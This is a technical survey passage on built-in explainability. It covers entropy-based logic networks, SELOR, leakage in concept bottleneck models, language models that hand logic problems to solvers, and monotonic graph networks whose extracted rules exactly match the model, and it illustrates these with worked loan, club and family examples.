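Suppose the bank uses this method with the concepts "low debt", "steady income" and "owns a car". To keep the arithmetic short, the network for the class "approve" has a single unit, and training has given the three concepts weights of 5, 4.8 and 1. With τ = 1 the relevance values are 0.544, 0.446 and 0.010. Their entropy is 0.74, whereas three equal values would have an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10. The relative weights are 1, 0.819 and 0.018, so the unit computes

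sum = 5 · (low debt) + 3.93 · (steady income) + 0.02 · (owns a car)

and the network approves the loan if the sum exceeds 7. The table shows four applicants.

| Low debt | Steady income | Owns a car | Sum | Decision | First two concepts, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 8.0 | approve | true, true |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.3 | refuse | true, false |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.1 | refuse | false, true |
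| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | refuse | false, false |

The procedure drops car ownership, because its relative weight is far below 0.5. The local explanation for the first applicant is "low debt AND steady income", and since no other row leads to approval, this is also the global rule for the class:

IF low debt AND steady income THEN approve

Each class has its own relevance weights. If the class "refuse" keeps the same two concepts, the last three applicants each have a different local explanation: low debt without steady income, steady income without low debt, and neither. Joined with "or", these simplify to "NOT low debt OR NOT steady income".

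Entropy-based logic networks give both local and global explanations. Michel–Delétie and Sarker list them only as local. That seems too narrow, because the rule for a class describes every input the network assigned to that class.

However, the rule describes a version of the network in which concept scores are rounded to true or false. A fifth applicant scores 0.9 for low debt and 0.55 for steady income. Both count as true, so the rule approves the loan, but the sum is 6.7 and the network refuses it. In this small network, the rule approves everyone the network approves, because the sum cannot exceed 7 if either concept is below 0.5. But it also approves some people whom the network refuses, so it is not sound. The label "built-in" fits the selection of concepts, which is part of the computation, better than it fits the final formula.

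Barbiero and colleagues tested the networks on intensive-care records, data about political systems, handwritten digits and bird photographs. They report concise rules, higher accuracy than the readable models they compared, including decision trees, and about the same accuracy as black-box models. These accuracy figures are for the network, which uses the unrounded scores, and not for the formula. A decision tree predicts by following its own branches, so its rules have a fidelity of 100 per cent. An entropy-based network's formula must be tested separately to see how often it agrees with the network, and any loss of fidelity counts against the gain in accuracy over a tree.

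### Replacing the last layer with a rule

A system avoids this gap between rule and network if it has to decide by the rule it shows. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2022) proposed such a system, SELOR, in *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning*. SELOR takes an existing deep model and replaces its last layer, which would turn the model's internal representation of an input into a label, with a rule generator.

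Take a restaurant review. The deep model reads it, and the generator builds a rule one condition at a time, choosing only among conditions that are true of this review, such as "contains *awesome* at least twice". A second component then estimates the label from the rule alone, by asking how training reviews that meet the conditions were labelled. If n reviews meet them and m of those are positive, the estimate is

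P(positive | rule) = (m + β) / (n + 2β)

where training sets β, and the 2 is the number of classes. With β = 1, a rule that covers 200 reviews, 180 of them positive, gets 181/202, or 0.90. A rule that covers only two reviews, both positive, gets 3/4. The formula thus penalises rules with little evidence. Counting for every possible rule would be impossible, since there were about 6 trillion in one experiment, so SELOR trains a small network on 10,000 sampled rules to predict the counts.

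SELOR suits many models because it needs only their last hidden layer. Lee and colleagues attached it to the language models BERT and RoBERTa for reviews and news headlines, and to a three-layer network that predicted from census data whether someone earned over 50,000 dollars. Averaged over five combinations of data and model, SELOR scored 77.97 on a measure that combines precision and recall, against 77.98 for the original models. Because of this flexibility, SELOR is the only built-in method that Michel–Delétie and Sarker list as model-agnostic. The conversion involves retraining, so the user gets an explanation of the converted model, not the original.

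Lee and colleagues then asked nine native English speakers to judge explanations for 50 reviews and 50 people from the census table. Each participant saw explanations from five methods, all displayed as lists of features, and said whether each was "good", meaning that it naturally led to the prediction. LIME and Anchor explain a trained model by querying it, while SENN and RCN are built into the model.

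| Method | Good, reviews (%) | Good, census (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SELOR | 94.4 | 90.7 |
| LIME | 89.8 | 42.7 |
| Anchor | 84.4 | 52.7 |
| RCN | 64.0 | 60.9 |
| SENN | 34.4 | 46.0 |

The panel had only nine people, although SELOR's lead was statistically significant in every comparison. The larger limitation is that participants judged whether a reason sounded right and could not know whether the model had used it. Lee and colleagues suggest that LIME's explanations were rated best less often because the underlying model may rely on irrelevant words. If so, LIME was rated lower for correctly reporting a flaw in the model. The study supports the claim that people accept the reasons SELOR gives, but it does not show that those reasons are faithful to the model.

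SELOR's design ensures that the label follows from the rule, but it does not explain why the network selected that rule. For the review "the food was amazing, but I will never come back", both "contains *amazing*" and "contains *never*" are true, and they point to opposite labels. The generator processes the whole review before it selects a rule. If it selects "contains *never*", the user sees a valid rule with a negative conclusion but does not learn why that word outweighed the other.

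Users can change which conditions such rules may contain without retraining the model. Lee and colleagues did this with the word "vegas", which appeared in many explanations of positive reviews although it seemed to have little to do with sentiment. Removing it affected 169 reviews. The model sometimes switched to more sensible words such as "worth", but sometimes to "las". It also misclassified at least one review that it had previously classified correctly, which suggests that "vegas" had been useful evidence. In practice, SELOR is also limited to local explanations. The rule "awesome AND tasty" covers only 0.37 per cent of the reviews, so describing the whole model would take a very large number of such rules.

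### When a concept score carries more than the concept

In the worked example, a score of 0.55 for steady income led to a refusal and a score of 0.9 to an approval, although both scores mean "true". The network can use this difference. Suppose the bank's past clerks approved only Riverside applicants, and every applicant in the sample has a steady income and a low-debt score of 0.9. During joint training, g can learn to score steady income at 0.95 for people from Riverside and at 0.55 for everyone else. The sums are then 8.2 and 6.7, so the network approves the Riverside applicants and refuses the others.

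All the concepts are correct after rounding, and each approval comes with the explanation "low debt AND steady income". But the network decided every case by district, which isn't on the list of concepts. This is concept leakage, in which the predicted scores contain information about the label that the concepts do not. In a reasoning shortcut, by contrast, the symbol itself has the wrong meaning. Checking concept accuracy exposes a shortcut, but it would reveal no problem with the bank's network. Low fidelity would be a warning sign, because the rule also approves the applicants the network refused. But fidelity would be high if the test sample came almost entirely from Riverside.

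The problem became known soon after Koh and colleagues' paper. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu (2021) examined which parts of the input the concept scores depended on and found that the scores did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Margeloiu questioned joint training in particular, which Koh and colleagues had favoured. Joint training leaves room for leakage because the final label directly influences the scores. For the birds, Koh and colleagues had also set λ to only 0.01, which keeps the concept loss small relative to the task loss.

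Yet sequential training also leaks information, even though it trains g without the label. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to the use of soft scores instead of true-or-false values, and describes a dataset in which the true concept doesn't help predict the label. If a classifier can still predict the label from the concept scores, the scores must contain other information. A network that learns to recognise a concept also responds to other features of the image, and these affect the exact value of the score.

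### Measuring leakage

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the amount of information that the soft scores ĉ add about the label y once the true-or-false concepts c are known:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here H is the uncertainty that remains about the label, in bits. All of the bank's applicants in the example have low debt and steady income. If half of them come from Riverside, knowing these two concepts leaves the decision as uncertain as a coin toss, or 1 bit. The exact scores determine the decision, so the remaining uncertainty is 0 and the leakage is 1 bit.

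These quantities are easy to calculate for two groups of applicants but hard to estimate for hundreds of continuous scores. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested an information-based measure mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the leakage. The measure followed the expected trends, but its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate it.

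*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, also from 2025, offers a more practical test. The test ranks the concepts by how strongly they correlate with the label. Starting with the weakest, it trains one simple classifier on the concepts' true values and another on their predicted scores. Weak concepts should be poor predictors of the label, so if the second classifier does much better, the scores probably contain information beyond these concepts. The test repeats this while adding concepts one at a time and averages the second classifier's advantage.

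Leakage can also occur between concepts, for example if the score for "steady income" carries information about debt that the true value does not. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes two measures, one for extra information about the label and one for extra information about other concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated both for four designs. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 for the label and 0.012 for other concepts. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, had 0.098 and 0.024. A probabilistic design leaked most, at 0.108 and 0.041. These figures come from a single training run per design, so small differences mean little.

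The fourth design had excellent leakage scores of 0.002 and zero, but it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts. A low score shows that the concepts contain nothing extra, but it doesn't show that the model uses them. Concepts that played no part in the prediction help a user no more than leaky ones do.

### Later designs

The simplest remedy is to give f only true-or-false values. In the bank example, f would then receive the same input for every applicant, so it could no longer favour Riverside and its rule would describe what it does. But it would match only half of the clerks' past decisions, while the leaky network matched them all. Many real concept lists also leave out information needed for the task. A list of bird attributes, for example, may not include everything that separates 200 species. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes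 that confining the label predictor to an inadequate bottleneck can substantially reduce its performance. Some designs therefore also give the predictor other features of the input, which the paper counts as a direct route for leakage.

The Deep Concept Reasoner (Pietro Barbiero and co-authors, 2023) is designed to combine the richer representation with a readable rule. It represents each concept by a list of numbers, as concept embedding models do, but uses these lists only to decide which concepts belong in the rule and whether each should be true or false. It then executes the rule on the ordinary concept scores to get the label, whereas an entropy-based network does not execute its formula. The rule can differ from one input to the next, so a global explanation requires collecting many rules.

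*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (David Debot and co-authors, 2024) restricts the choice further. Its system learns a limited set of rules, and for each input a network selects one, which the system evaluates on the predicted concepts. People can read all the rules before deployment and check, for example, that none approves a loan to someone with high debt. Neither design solves the problem that arose with SELOR, because a network still chooses the rule and may base its choice on features that no concept names. If the bank's rules included one that approves low-debt applicants and another that refuses anyone without a car, the network could apply the first to Riverside residents and the second to everyone else.

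Another group of methods works on the concept representations. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that an ordinary bottleneck requires each representation to predict its concept but allows it to contain other information too. Its Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models also require the concept to predict the representation. g is then penalized for giving 0.95 to Riverside and 0.55 to everyone else, because knowing that "steady income" is true isn't enough to predict which of the two scores g gave. This limits the information the scores can carry, but f still needs the right list of concepts to be accurate.

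## Language models that hand the reasoning to a solver

A person must write DeepProbLog's program and choose the concepts in a concept bottleneck. A large language model can instead write new symbols for each question by translating the question into logical formulas or computer code. A solver, which is a program that follows fixed rules of inference, then computes the answer. The user can read the formulas and the proof, or run the code again.

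Earlier versions of this design worked on pictures. For the question "How many red cubes are there?", one network detected the objects in the picture and another turned the question into a short program: keep the red objects, keep the cubes among them, and count what remains. An interpreter ran this program on the detected objects. Mao and co-authors published such a system in 2019. In *Logic-LM* (2023), Pan, Albalak and colleagues cite it among earlier hybrids, which they criticise for needing specialised modules or being hard to train. A general language model, by contrast, needs only instructions and a few examples.

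### From sentences to a proof

Suppose a language model translates four statements about a club's members into first-order logic, a language for statements that use "every" and "some".

| | Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only members may vote. | ∀x (MayVote(x) → Member(x)) |
| 2 | No student is a member. | ∀x (Student(x) → ¬Member(x)) |
| 3 | Cleo is a student. | Student(Cleo) |
| 4 | Ben is a member. | Member(Ben) |

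Here ∀x means "for every x", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". The first formula means "for every x, if x may vote, then x is a member".

May Cleo vote? The language model translates the question as MayVote(Cleo), and the solver tries to prove both this formula and its negation. It answers "true" if it proves the formula, "false" if it proves the negation, and "uncertain" if it proves neither. Here it can prove the negation:

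- Assume MayVote(Cleo).
- Then Member(Cleo), by formula 1.
- But ¬Member(Cleo), by formulas 2 and 3.
- This is a contradiction, so ¬MayVote(Cleo).

The answer is "false", and the four steps are the explanation. The answer to "May Ben vote?" is "uncertain", because voters have to be members but the club may have other conditions, such as a minimum age.

If the language model mistranslates the first sentence as ∀x (Member(x) → MayVote(x)), or "every member may vote", the solver proves that Ben may vote because he is a member. The proof is valid, but the answer is wrong. For Cleo, the solver no longer finds a proof and answers "uncertain". The question "Is Cleo a member?" still gets the right answer because its proof uses only formulas 2 and 3, so a right answer doesn't show that the translation was right.

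The solver cannot detect the mistake because it has only the formulas, not the sentences. It also doesn't use the meaning of names such as "Member", which are only hints for human readers. In *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey of this kind of translation, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) point out that a formula stays logically the same if someone replaces all its names with arbitrary labels.

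### LINC and Logic-LM

Two systems from 2023 established the design. One of them, *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023), had a language model translate each problem into logical formulas ten times, ran an older theorem prover called Prover9 on every translation, and took the most common answer. The paper compared this with "chain of thought", in which the model reasons step by step in ordinary language, and with a version where the model wrote the formulas but then answered without the prover.

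On FOLIO, a set of expert-written logic problems, the small model StarCoder+ got 56.0 per cent right with the prover and 41.8 per cent with the best alternative. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 62.6 and 54.9 per cent. GPT-4 did slightly worse with the prover (72.5 per cent) than with chain of thought (75.3 per cent), but this difference could easily be due to chance. The prover helped more on ProofWriter, a set of computer-generated problems with many premises and proofs of up to five steps, where GPT-3.5 reached 96.4 per cent and GPT-4 98.3 per cent. Writing formulas without running the prover did not help, so the gain came from the prover, not the more formal language.

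With GPT-4 on FOLIO, LINC and chain of thought made different mistakes. When LINC answered "true" or "false", it was right 93 per cent of the time, against 81 per cent for chain of thought. But it correctly answered only 60 per cent of the problems whose answer was true or false, against 75 per cent for chain of thought. Olausson and colleagues explain that translating a problem into logic often loses information but rarely adds false information. In one problem, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry has read *Walden*. No formula stated that Harry is a person, so the prover could not conclude that he gained knowledge. In another, the model translated "Nazi German politician" as a single property, so the prover could not derive that the man was German.

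Logic-LM chooses one of four solvers based on the problem type. If the solver rejects a formula, the language model receives the error message and tries again. If the system still has no usable formula, it falls back on chain of thought. The table gives GPT-4's results without these revisions. The last column is the share of problems for which the solver could run the formulas at all.

| Problems | Chain of thought (% right) | Logic-LM (% right) | Formulas that ran (%) |
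|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (generated deductions) | 98.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| ProofWriter | 68.1 | 79.7 | 99.0 |
| FOLIO | 70.6 | 78.9 | 79.9 |
| LogicalDeduction (ordering objects) | 75.3 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission test) | 35.1 | 43.0 | 32.6 |

The solver improved accuracy on four of the five datasets. But on the law school questions it could run only about a third of the formulas, and 60 per cent of the resulting answers were right. Those answers account for about 20 percentage points of the 43 per cent overall accuracy on these questions. The other correct answers came from chain of thought, so more than half of all the correct answers had no proof.

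After revision, more of the law school formulas ran (39.8 per cent), but the accuracy of their answers fell slightly, to 58.8 per cent. An error message can help the model fix a formula's grammar, but a grammatical formula with the wrong meaning produces none. In one ordering problem, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above", and the solver accepted the reversed constraint.

### Where a solver helps

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) repeated the comparison with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. GPT-4o wrote programs in Prolog or Python, which a solver then ran. Where the paper tested both languages, the table shows the better result.

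| Problems | Chain of thought (% right) | With solver (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with large numbers | 69.1 | 78.0 |
| Zebra puzzles, all sizes | 28.2 | 71.7 |
| Zebra puzzles, hard | 8.9 | 62.1 |
| EntailmentBank | 81.8 | 27.4 |

A zebra puzzle gives clues about a row of houses, and the reader has to work out the colour, owner, pet and other features of each. With six houses and six features, there are 720⁶ possible arrangements, or more than 10¹⁷. A solver can search them systematically by trying a value and going back when it leads to a contradiction. Language models did this poorly when they reasoned in words. With a solver, even CodeLlama-13B solved 35.2 per cent of the puzzles, more than GPT-4o, a much stronger model, did alone.

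EntailmentBank has the same problem as Harry and his book, because the connections between its natural sentences often depend on unstated knowledge. According to He and Wang, solvers help when a problem requires a lot of search but little implicit reasoning. The low score on EntailmentBank may exaggerate the weakness, because GPT-4o translated those problems without an example to follow. On the zebra puzzles, one good example raised accuracy with Python from 38.1 to 71.7 per cent.

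Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear how large these gaps are now. Better models should make fewer mistakes both when they reason on their own and when they translate problems for a solver.

### How often the translation is wrong

Published figures for translation quality differ, partly because researchers measure different things. GPT-4 scored about 52 per cent in FOLIO's own evaluation and about 80 per cent on MALLS, a larger set of sentences and formulas. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, found faults in both measures. FOLIO's evaluation checks only whether the formulas lead to the right answer, so a problem with one wrong formula can score the same as one with every formula wrong.

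The MALLS measure compares two formulas by the share of truth-value combinations on which they agree. For the club's first sentence, the right and wrong formulas agree on two of the four combinations of "member" and "may vote", so the wrong one would score 0.5. But according to the 2026 survey by Brunello and colleagues, the measure matches the names in the two formulas in whatever way gives the highest score. It can therefore match "member" in one formula with "may vote" in the other, which gives the reversed rule a score of 1. A formula that only replaced "for every x" with "for some x" would also score 1, because the measure ignores these words. Some of the reference formulas are also wrong. Under the MALLS guidelines, "there is a turtle that has a shell and can swim" is an acceptable translation of "A turtle has a shell and can swim", even though the original sentence is about turtles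 in general.

Brunello and colleagues therefore gave each model a list of predicates with their meanings and used a solver to check whether the model's formula was equivalent to the reference. They report strong results for o3-mini, GPT-4o-mini and two Qwen3 models. The 2026 survey reaches the same conclusion about leading reasoning models, but adds that no existing work directly evaluates how well models choose the predicates. In LINC, the language model has to choose them itself, as it did with "Nazi German politician", so good results with a supplied list cover only part of what the system has to do.

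Legal rules are a harder test than single sentences. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code. There were no reference formulas to compare the models' translations against, so the study used a round trip. The model translates a rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

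They agreed for 44.7 per cent of the traffic rules with Claude and 61.3 per cent with GPT, and for 62.3 and 67.1 per cent of the wildlife rules. These figures show that the translations were far from stable, although both models had a fixed vocabulary. They don't give the error rate of the first translation, because a disagreement may come from a later step. Rules with exceptions, nested conditions or thresholds that depend on another quantity were among the hardest to fix.

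### Checking a formula against its sentence

When the two formulas disagreed, Amrollahi and colleagues asked a language model which step had failed and redid that step, up to three times. This raised agreement to between 79 and 86 per cent. GPT was poor at finding the faulty step. When Claude took over that task, agreement reached 90.7 per cent on the traffic rules and 94.7 per cent on the wildlife rules.

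But agreement is only indirect evidence that a formula is right. The mistranslated club rule would pass the test, because its formula translates back into English as "Every member may vote", which leads to the same wrong formula. To estimate how often this happens, Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate model to compare each rule with its back-translation. Rules that failed the solver's check were about twice as likely to have changed in meaning as those that passed. About 16 per cent of the rules that passed also seemed to have changed, although the comparison model is unreliable on legal text.

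Comparing two candidate translations can expose this kind of mistake. Brunello and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Ryu and co-authors in which a solver looks for a situation that fits one formula but not the other. In the club example, this could be a member who isn't allowed to vote. A language model then decides which formula fits the sentence better. A person could also make this choice, and might find it easier to say whether "only members may vote" allows such a member than to judge the direction of an arrow. The method doesn't help if both candidates contain the same mistake.

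Other methods compare the formula with the sentence directly. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) gives a language model a checklist that covers the order of arguments, negation, "every" and "some", and numbers. The model has to quote the part of the sentence that each formula represents. For "A man sleeps", it should accept a formula that adds that the man is a person, but reject one that adds that he is old.

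A judge of this kind also needs to recognise when it lacks information. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which people linked individual phrases to parts of formulas and labelled whether the meanings matched. A companion set of 146 items leaves out the context and assumptions. Astra, one of the models tested, recognised only 28.2 per cent of the undecidable items as undecidable.

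Unstated knowledge makes translation even harder. A translator has to add facts that the text leaves out, such as that Harry is a person, but it must not add assumptions just to make an argument valid. *FaithformBench* (2026), a test for translating written reasoning steps, applies the same standard to invalid steps, so a translation that repairs a bad argument fails. Amrollahi and colleagues cite evidence that language models introduce assumptions into legal text that the source doesn't contain.

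No method can automatically determine whether every translation into logic is right. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) explains that a solver can check whether two formulas are equivalent, but only the user knows what the original sentence was supposed to mean. If the club's secretary wrote "only members may vote" but meant that all members, and nobody else, may vote, even a correct translation of her words would not capture what she meant. Because language is ambiguous, *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) asks for a correct translation rather than the single authoritative one.

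### What the proof guarantees

If the solver works correctly, a proof guarantees only that the conclusion is true whenever the formulas it uses are true. The formulas may not match the sentences, and the sentences may be false or leave out something relevant. With GPT-4, LINC answered "uncertain" to 57 per cent of the FOLIO problems. That answer usually comes with no proof, and it may mean that the premises don't settle the question, that the translation lost a fact, or that the prover ran out of time.

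Researchers who study translation into logic call a formula "faithful" if it keeps the meaning of its sentence. An explanation, however, is faithful if it accurately describes the computation that produced the answer. The proof that Ben may vote is a faithful explanation, because the solver did derive the answer this way, but it rests on an unfaithful formula that misrepresents the club's rule. Pan and colleagues therefore promise faithful reasoning only if the problem is formulated correctly.

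The proof is a built-in explanation of the solver's step, but the language model's choice of formulas remains as opaque as any other network output. A reader can compare each formula with the sentence it translates, which is easier than finding out what a DeepProbLog network has learned to treat as a "1". The explanation is local, covering only one answer, because the language model writes new formulas for every question. DeepProbLog's fixed program describes the symbolic part of all its answers.

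This design is hard to classify as model-specific or model-agnostic. LINC worked with three language models without retraining them or using their weights, which suggests a model-agnostic method. But it does not explain an answer that a language model gives on its own. If GPT-4 answers "yes" directly and LINC later proves "yes", the proof shows how LINC reached its answer, and GPT-4 may have reached its own differently. GPT-4's errors on FOLIO support this caution. It got 74 problems wrong with chain of thought, LINC or both, but only 21 with both, and 16 of those 21 were ambiguous or faulty.

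### Whether stronger models still need a solver

If a language model can reason reliably, translating the problem for a solver may only add a chance for mistakes. GPT-4 did as well on FOLIO in 2023 without the prover as with it, and GPT-4o did much better without one on EntailmentBank. *Language Models can be Logical Solvers* (2023) trained a model, LogiPT, to imitate a solver's reasoning steps so that it could do the deduction itself.

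Apart from accuracy, a reason to use a solver is that its reasoning can be checked. A chain of thought can look like a proof without determining the answer. In one of Olausson and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 wrote that there was no evidence that platypuses are reptiles, and then answered "false" instead of "uncertain". A small program can check every step of a formal proof without relying on the language model. It could also check a formal proof written by a language model, so a model that reasons well enough to replace the solver could still leave a checkable record.

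Marra and colleagues add that testing a model once is different from checking each output during use. They also point out that solvers can handle problems with millions of variables, and that leading language models already use solvers and proof checkers as tools. But they accept that explanations may be optional where people already have good reason to trust a model.

A solver may well lose its accuracy advantage on short deductions from everyday sentences, but the record is still useful if someone can check the formulas as well as the proof. Checking is easy for the club's four sentences, but Amrollahi and colleagues consider it impractical to do by hand at scale for the Texas statutes, which needed nearly 200 predicates.

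## Monotonic graph networks: when extracted rules provably match the model

In the systems described so far, the rules either cover only part of the computation or sometimes disagree with the network. Researchers designed monotonic graph networks so that a set of rules gives the same output as the whole network on every input. This match is possible only because the design limits what the network can learn.

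### Facts that are missing from a graph

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts about entities, where each fact gives a property of one entity or a relation between two. Search engines and recommendation systems use large graphs of this kind. A very small one could describe a family:

- parent(Ann, Ben)
- parent(Ann, Cara)
- parent(Ben, Dan)
- sibling(Ben, Cara)
- female(Cara)

The first fact means that Ann is a parent of Ben. "Parent", "sibling" and "female" are predicates. The graph leaves out some true facts, such as that Cara is Ben's sister and that Ann is Dan's grandparent. Researchers call predicting these missing facts "knowledge graph completion".

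A person could write a rule for the first missing fact:

IF sibling(y, x) AND female(x) THEN sister(x, y)

Here x and y stand for any entities. Rules of this form belong to Datalog, a logical language whose basic version has no "not". Writing rules by hand for hundreds of predicates takes a long time, so researchers often train a network on the known facts instead. They then don't know which rules, if any, the network follows.

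### How a graph network scores a fact

*Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2022) first turns the facts into numbers. Each entity gets a node, and each pair of entities that occur together in a fact gets two, one for each order. The family has four entities and four such pairs, so it has 12 nodes. Each node has a list with one number per predicate, which is 1 if the graph contains that fact about the node and 0 otherwise. The node for Cara has a 1 for "female", and the node for (Ben, Cara) has a 1 for "sibling". Four types of link connect each pair to its first entity, its second entity and the same pair in reverse, and the two entities to each other.

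A graph neural network updates these lists layer by layer. In each layer, every node combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours, which is known as message passing. A monotonic graph network uses the formula

new list = σ(A · own list + Σ_c B_c · max_c + b)

where max_c contains the largest value of each number among the neighbours on links of type c. Training sets the weights A and B_c and the constants b, and σ is a simple function such as max(0, z). After the last layer, the network predicts every fact whose number reaches a threshold.

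Suppose a network with one layer has learned the following score for "sister":

score of sister(x, y) = max(0, sibling(y, x) + female(x) − 1)

The node for (Cara, Ben) gets the 1 for "sibling" from the reversed pair and the 1 for "female" from Cara's node, so its score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the network predicts that Cara is Ben's sister. For (Ben, Cara), both inputs are 0 and the score is 0, so the network does not predict that Ben is Cara's sister.

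### Three restrictions

A monotonic network must take the maximum over neighbours, whereas many other graph networks take a sum or an average. All weights in A and B_c must be zero or positive, although the constants in b may be negative, like the −1 above. The function σ and the threshold step must never give a smaller output for a larger input.

With these restrictions, adding facts to the graph never removes a prediction. A new fact changes some zeros to ones or adds nodes and links. This can raise a maximum but not lower it, and the weights and σ preserve the direction of the change through every layer.

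Replacing one entity with another throughout the graph doesn't remove a prediction either. If two neighbours become one, the maximum stays at least as high, whereas a sum could fall. This matters because different variables in a Datalog rule may stand for the same entity. The rule "IF parent(x, y) AND parent(x, z) THEN hasSeveralChildren(x)" also applies to the parent of an only child, since y and z can both be that child. A network that added up the children would not make this prediction for that parent.

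### Testing a rule once for all graphs

These two properties let us check whether a rule is sound, meaning that the network predicts everything the rule derives. To check the sister rule, we replace its variables with new names and build a graph containing only the rule's conditions, sibling(Q, P) and female(P). We then run the network on this graph. The score of sister(P, Q) is 1, so the rule is sound.

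A single test is enough because any graph to which the rule applies contains these two facts, with its own entities in place of P and Q. The graph may contain further facts, and one entity may replace both P and Q, but neither difference can remove the prediction. If we drop the condition female(x), the test graph contains only sibling(Q, P) and the score is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. This graph is a counterexample to the shorter rule, so that rule is unsound.

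The rules also have to be complete, which means that they derive everything the network predicts. Tena Cucala and colleagues prove this by constructing a rule for an arbitrary prediction:

1. Start at the node of the predicted fact and go back through the layers.
2. At each node, keep one neighbour that supplies the maximum for each number. The others made no difference to it.
3. Collect the facts about the nodes that remain, and replace the entities by variables, with a new variable for each neighbour added.
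4. Run the network on these facts alone. The same maxima occur and nothing exceeds them, so the network computes the same numbers and makes the same prediction. The rule has passed the test for soundness.

The number of layers limits how far such a rule can reach from its starting point, and the length of the lists limits how many branches it can have. Only finitely many rules of this shape exist, counting rules that differ only in variable names as one. In principle, a program could test them all and keep the sound ones, which together would reproduce the network exactly. Whether the rule for a given prediction is as short as possible remains an open question.

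The proof also shows that these networks cannot learn rules such as "IF parent(x, y) AND parent(y, z) THEN grandparent(x, z)", however much data they get. Ann and Dan don't occur together in any fact, so the pair has no node and the network cannot predict that Ann is Dan's grandparent.

### Accuracy and the number of rules

Tena Cucala and colleagues tested their network on 12 datasets, four from each of three well-known knowledge graphs. Half of the test facts were true and half were random, so guessing would score 50 per cent. They compared the network with AnyBURL, which searches the data for frequent patterns and turns them into rules, and with DRUM, which learns rules by training weights. The table gives the average accuracy for each group of four datasets.

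| Source of the facts | AnyBURL (%) | DRUM (%) | Monotonic network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 (general knowledge) | 70.3 | 68.2 | 67.8 |
| NELL-995 (facts gathered from the web) | 77.5 | 63.3 | 79.7 |
| WN18RR (relations between words) | 81.7 | 82.2 | 76.2 |

The monotonic network is competitive, but neither of the other systems is an unrestricted graph network, so these figures don't measure how much the restrictions reduce performance. Its errors were nearly all omissions. On every set, at least 96 per cent of the facts it predicted were true, but it found only 28 to 80 per cent of the true facts. The main reason was the limit on pairs, because it found 57 to 100 per cent when the researchers tested only pairs that already occurred together in some fact.

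They then extracted all the non-redundant rules with one or two conditions. On average, these rules found only 1.6 percentage points fewer of the true facts than the network did. Many were sensible, such as the rule that an athlete who led a team also played for it. The smallest set produced 22 rules, but the largest produced about 90,000, too many for a person to read. For a large graph, an exact rule set is therefore more useful for finding the rule behind one prediction or testing a worrying rule than for reading in full. If the bank used such a network, it could check with one small test whether "IF riverside(x) THEN approve(x)" is sound, and the answer would hold for all applicants.

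### Neural-LP and DRUM

Neural-LP and DRUM also produce Datalog rules, which their developers presented as explanations of what the models had learned. Both models learn weights for chains of relations, such as "contact, then diagnosis", and output the chains with the highest confidence as rules.

*Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which DRUM's rules do not match the model. A DRUM model predicts diagnoses from the chain "x had contact with z, and z has disease y". Both steps have a weight of 1, so each matching chain adds 1 to the score, and the model predicts a diagnosis if the score exceeds 1.5. If Alice had contact with Bob, who has flu, her score is 1 and the model predicts nothing. If she also had contact with Carol, who has flu too, her score is 2 and the model predicts flu.

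The extracted rule would be

IF contact(x, z) AND diagnose(z, y) THEN diagnose(x, y)

with a confidence of 1 · 1 = 1. Whoever extracts the rules has to choose a minimum confidence. With a minimum below 1, the rule is included and derives flu for Alice after contact with Bob alone, which the model does not predict. With a minimum of 1 or more, the rule is left out, and nothing explains the prediction after contact with both. No minimum gives a correct set of rules.

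The mismatch arises because DRUM counts chains, whereas a Datalog rule only requires at least one to exist. To require two contacts, the rule has to state that they are different people, which basic Datalog cannot express. If the rule only repeats the conditions for a second contact, both variables could stand for Bob.

Wang and colleagues prove that DRUM's rules are sound if the minimum confidence is at least as high as the model's own threshold. When they set the two equal, however, the rules derived less than 7 per cent of the facts that the models predicted. *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, 2022) shows that Neural-LP's rules can also be both unsound and incomplete. It proposes a modified model whose rules are always sound and complete, with comparable performance on several benchmarks.

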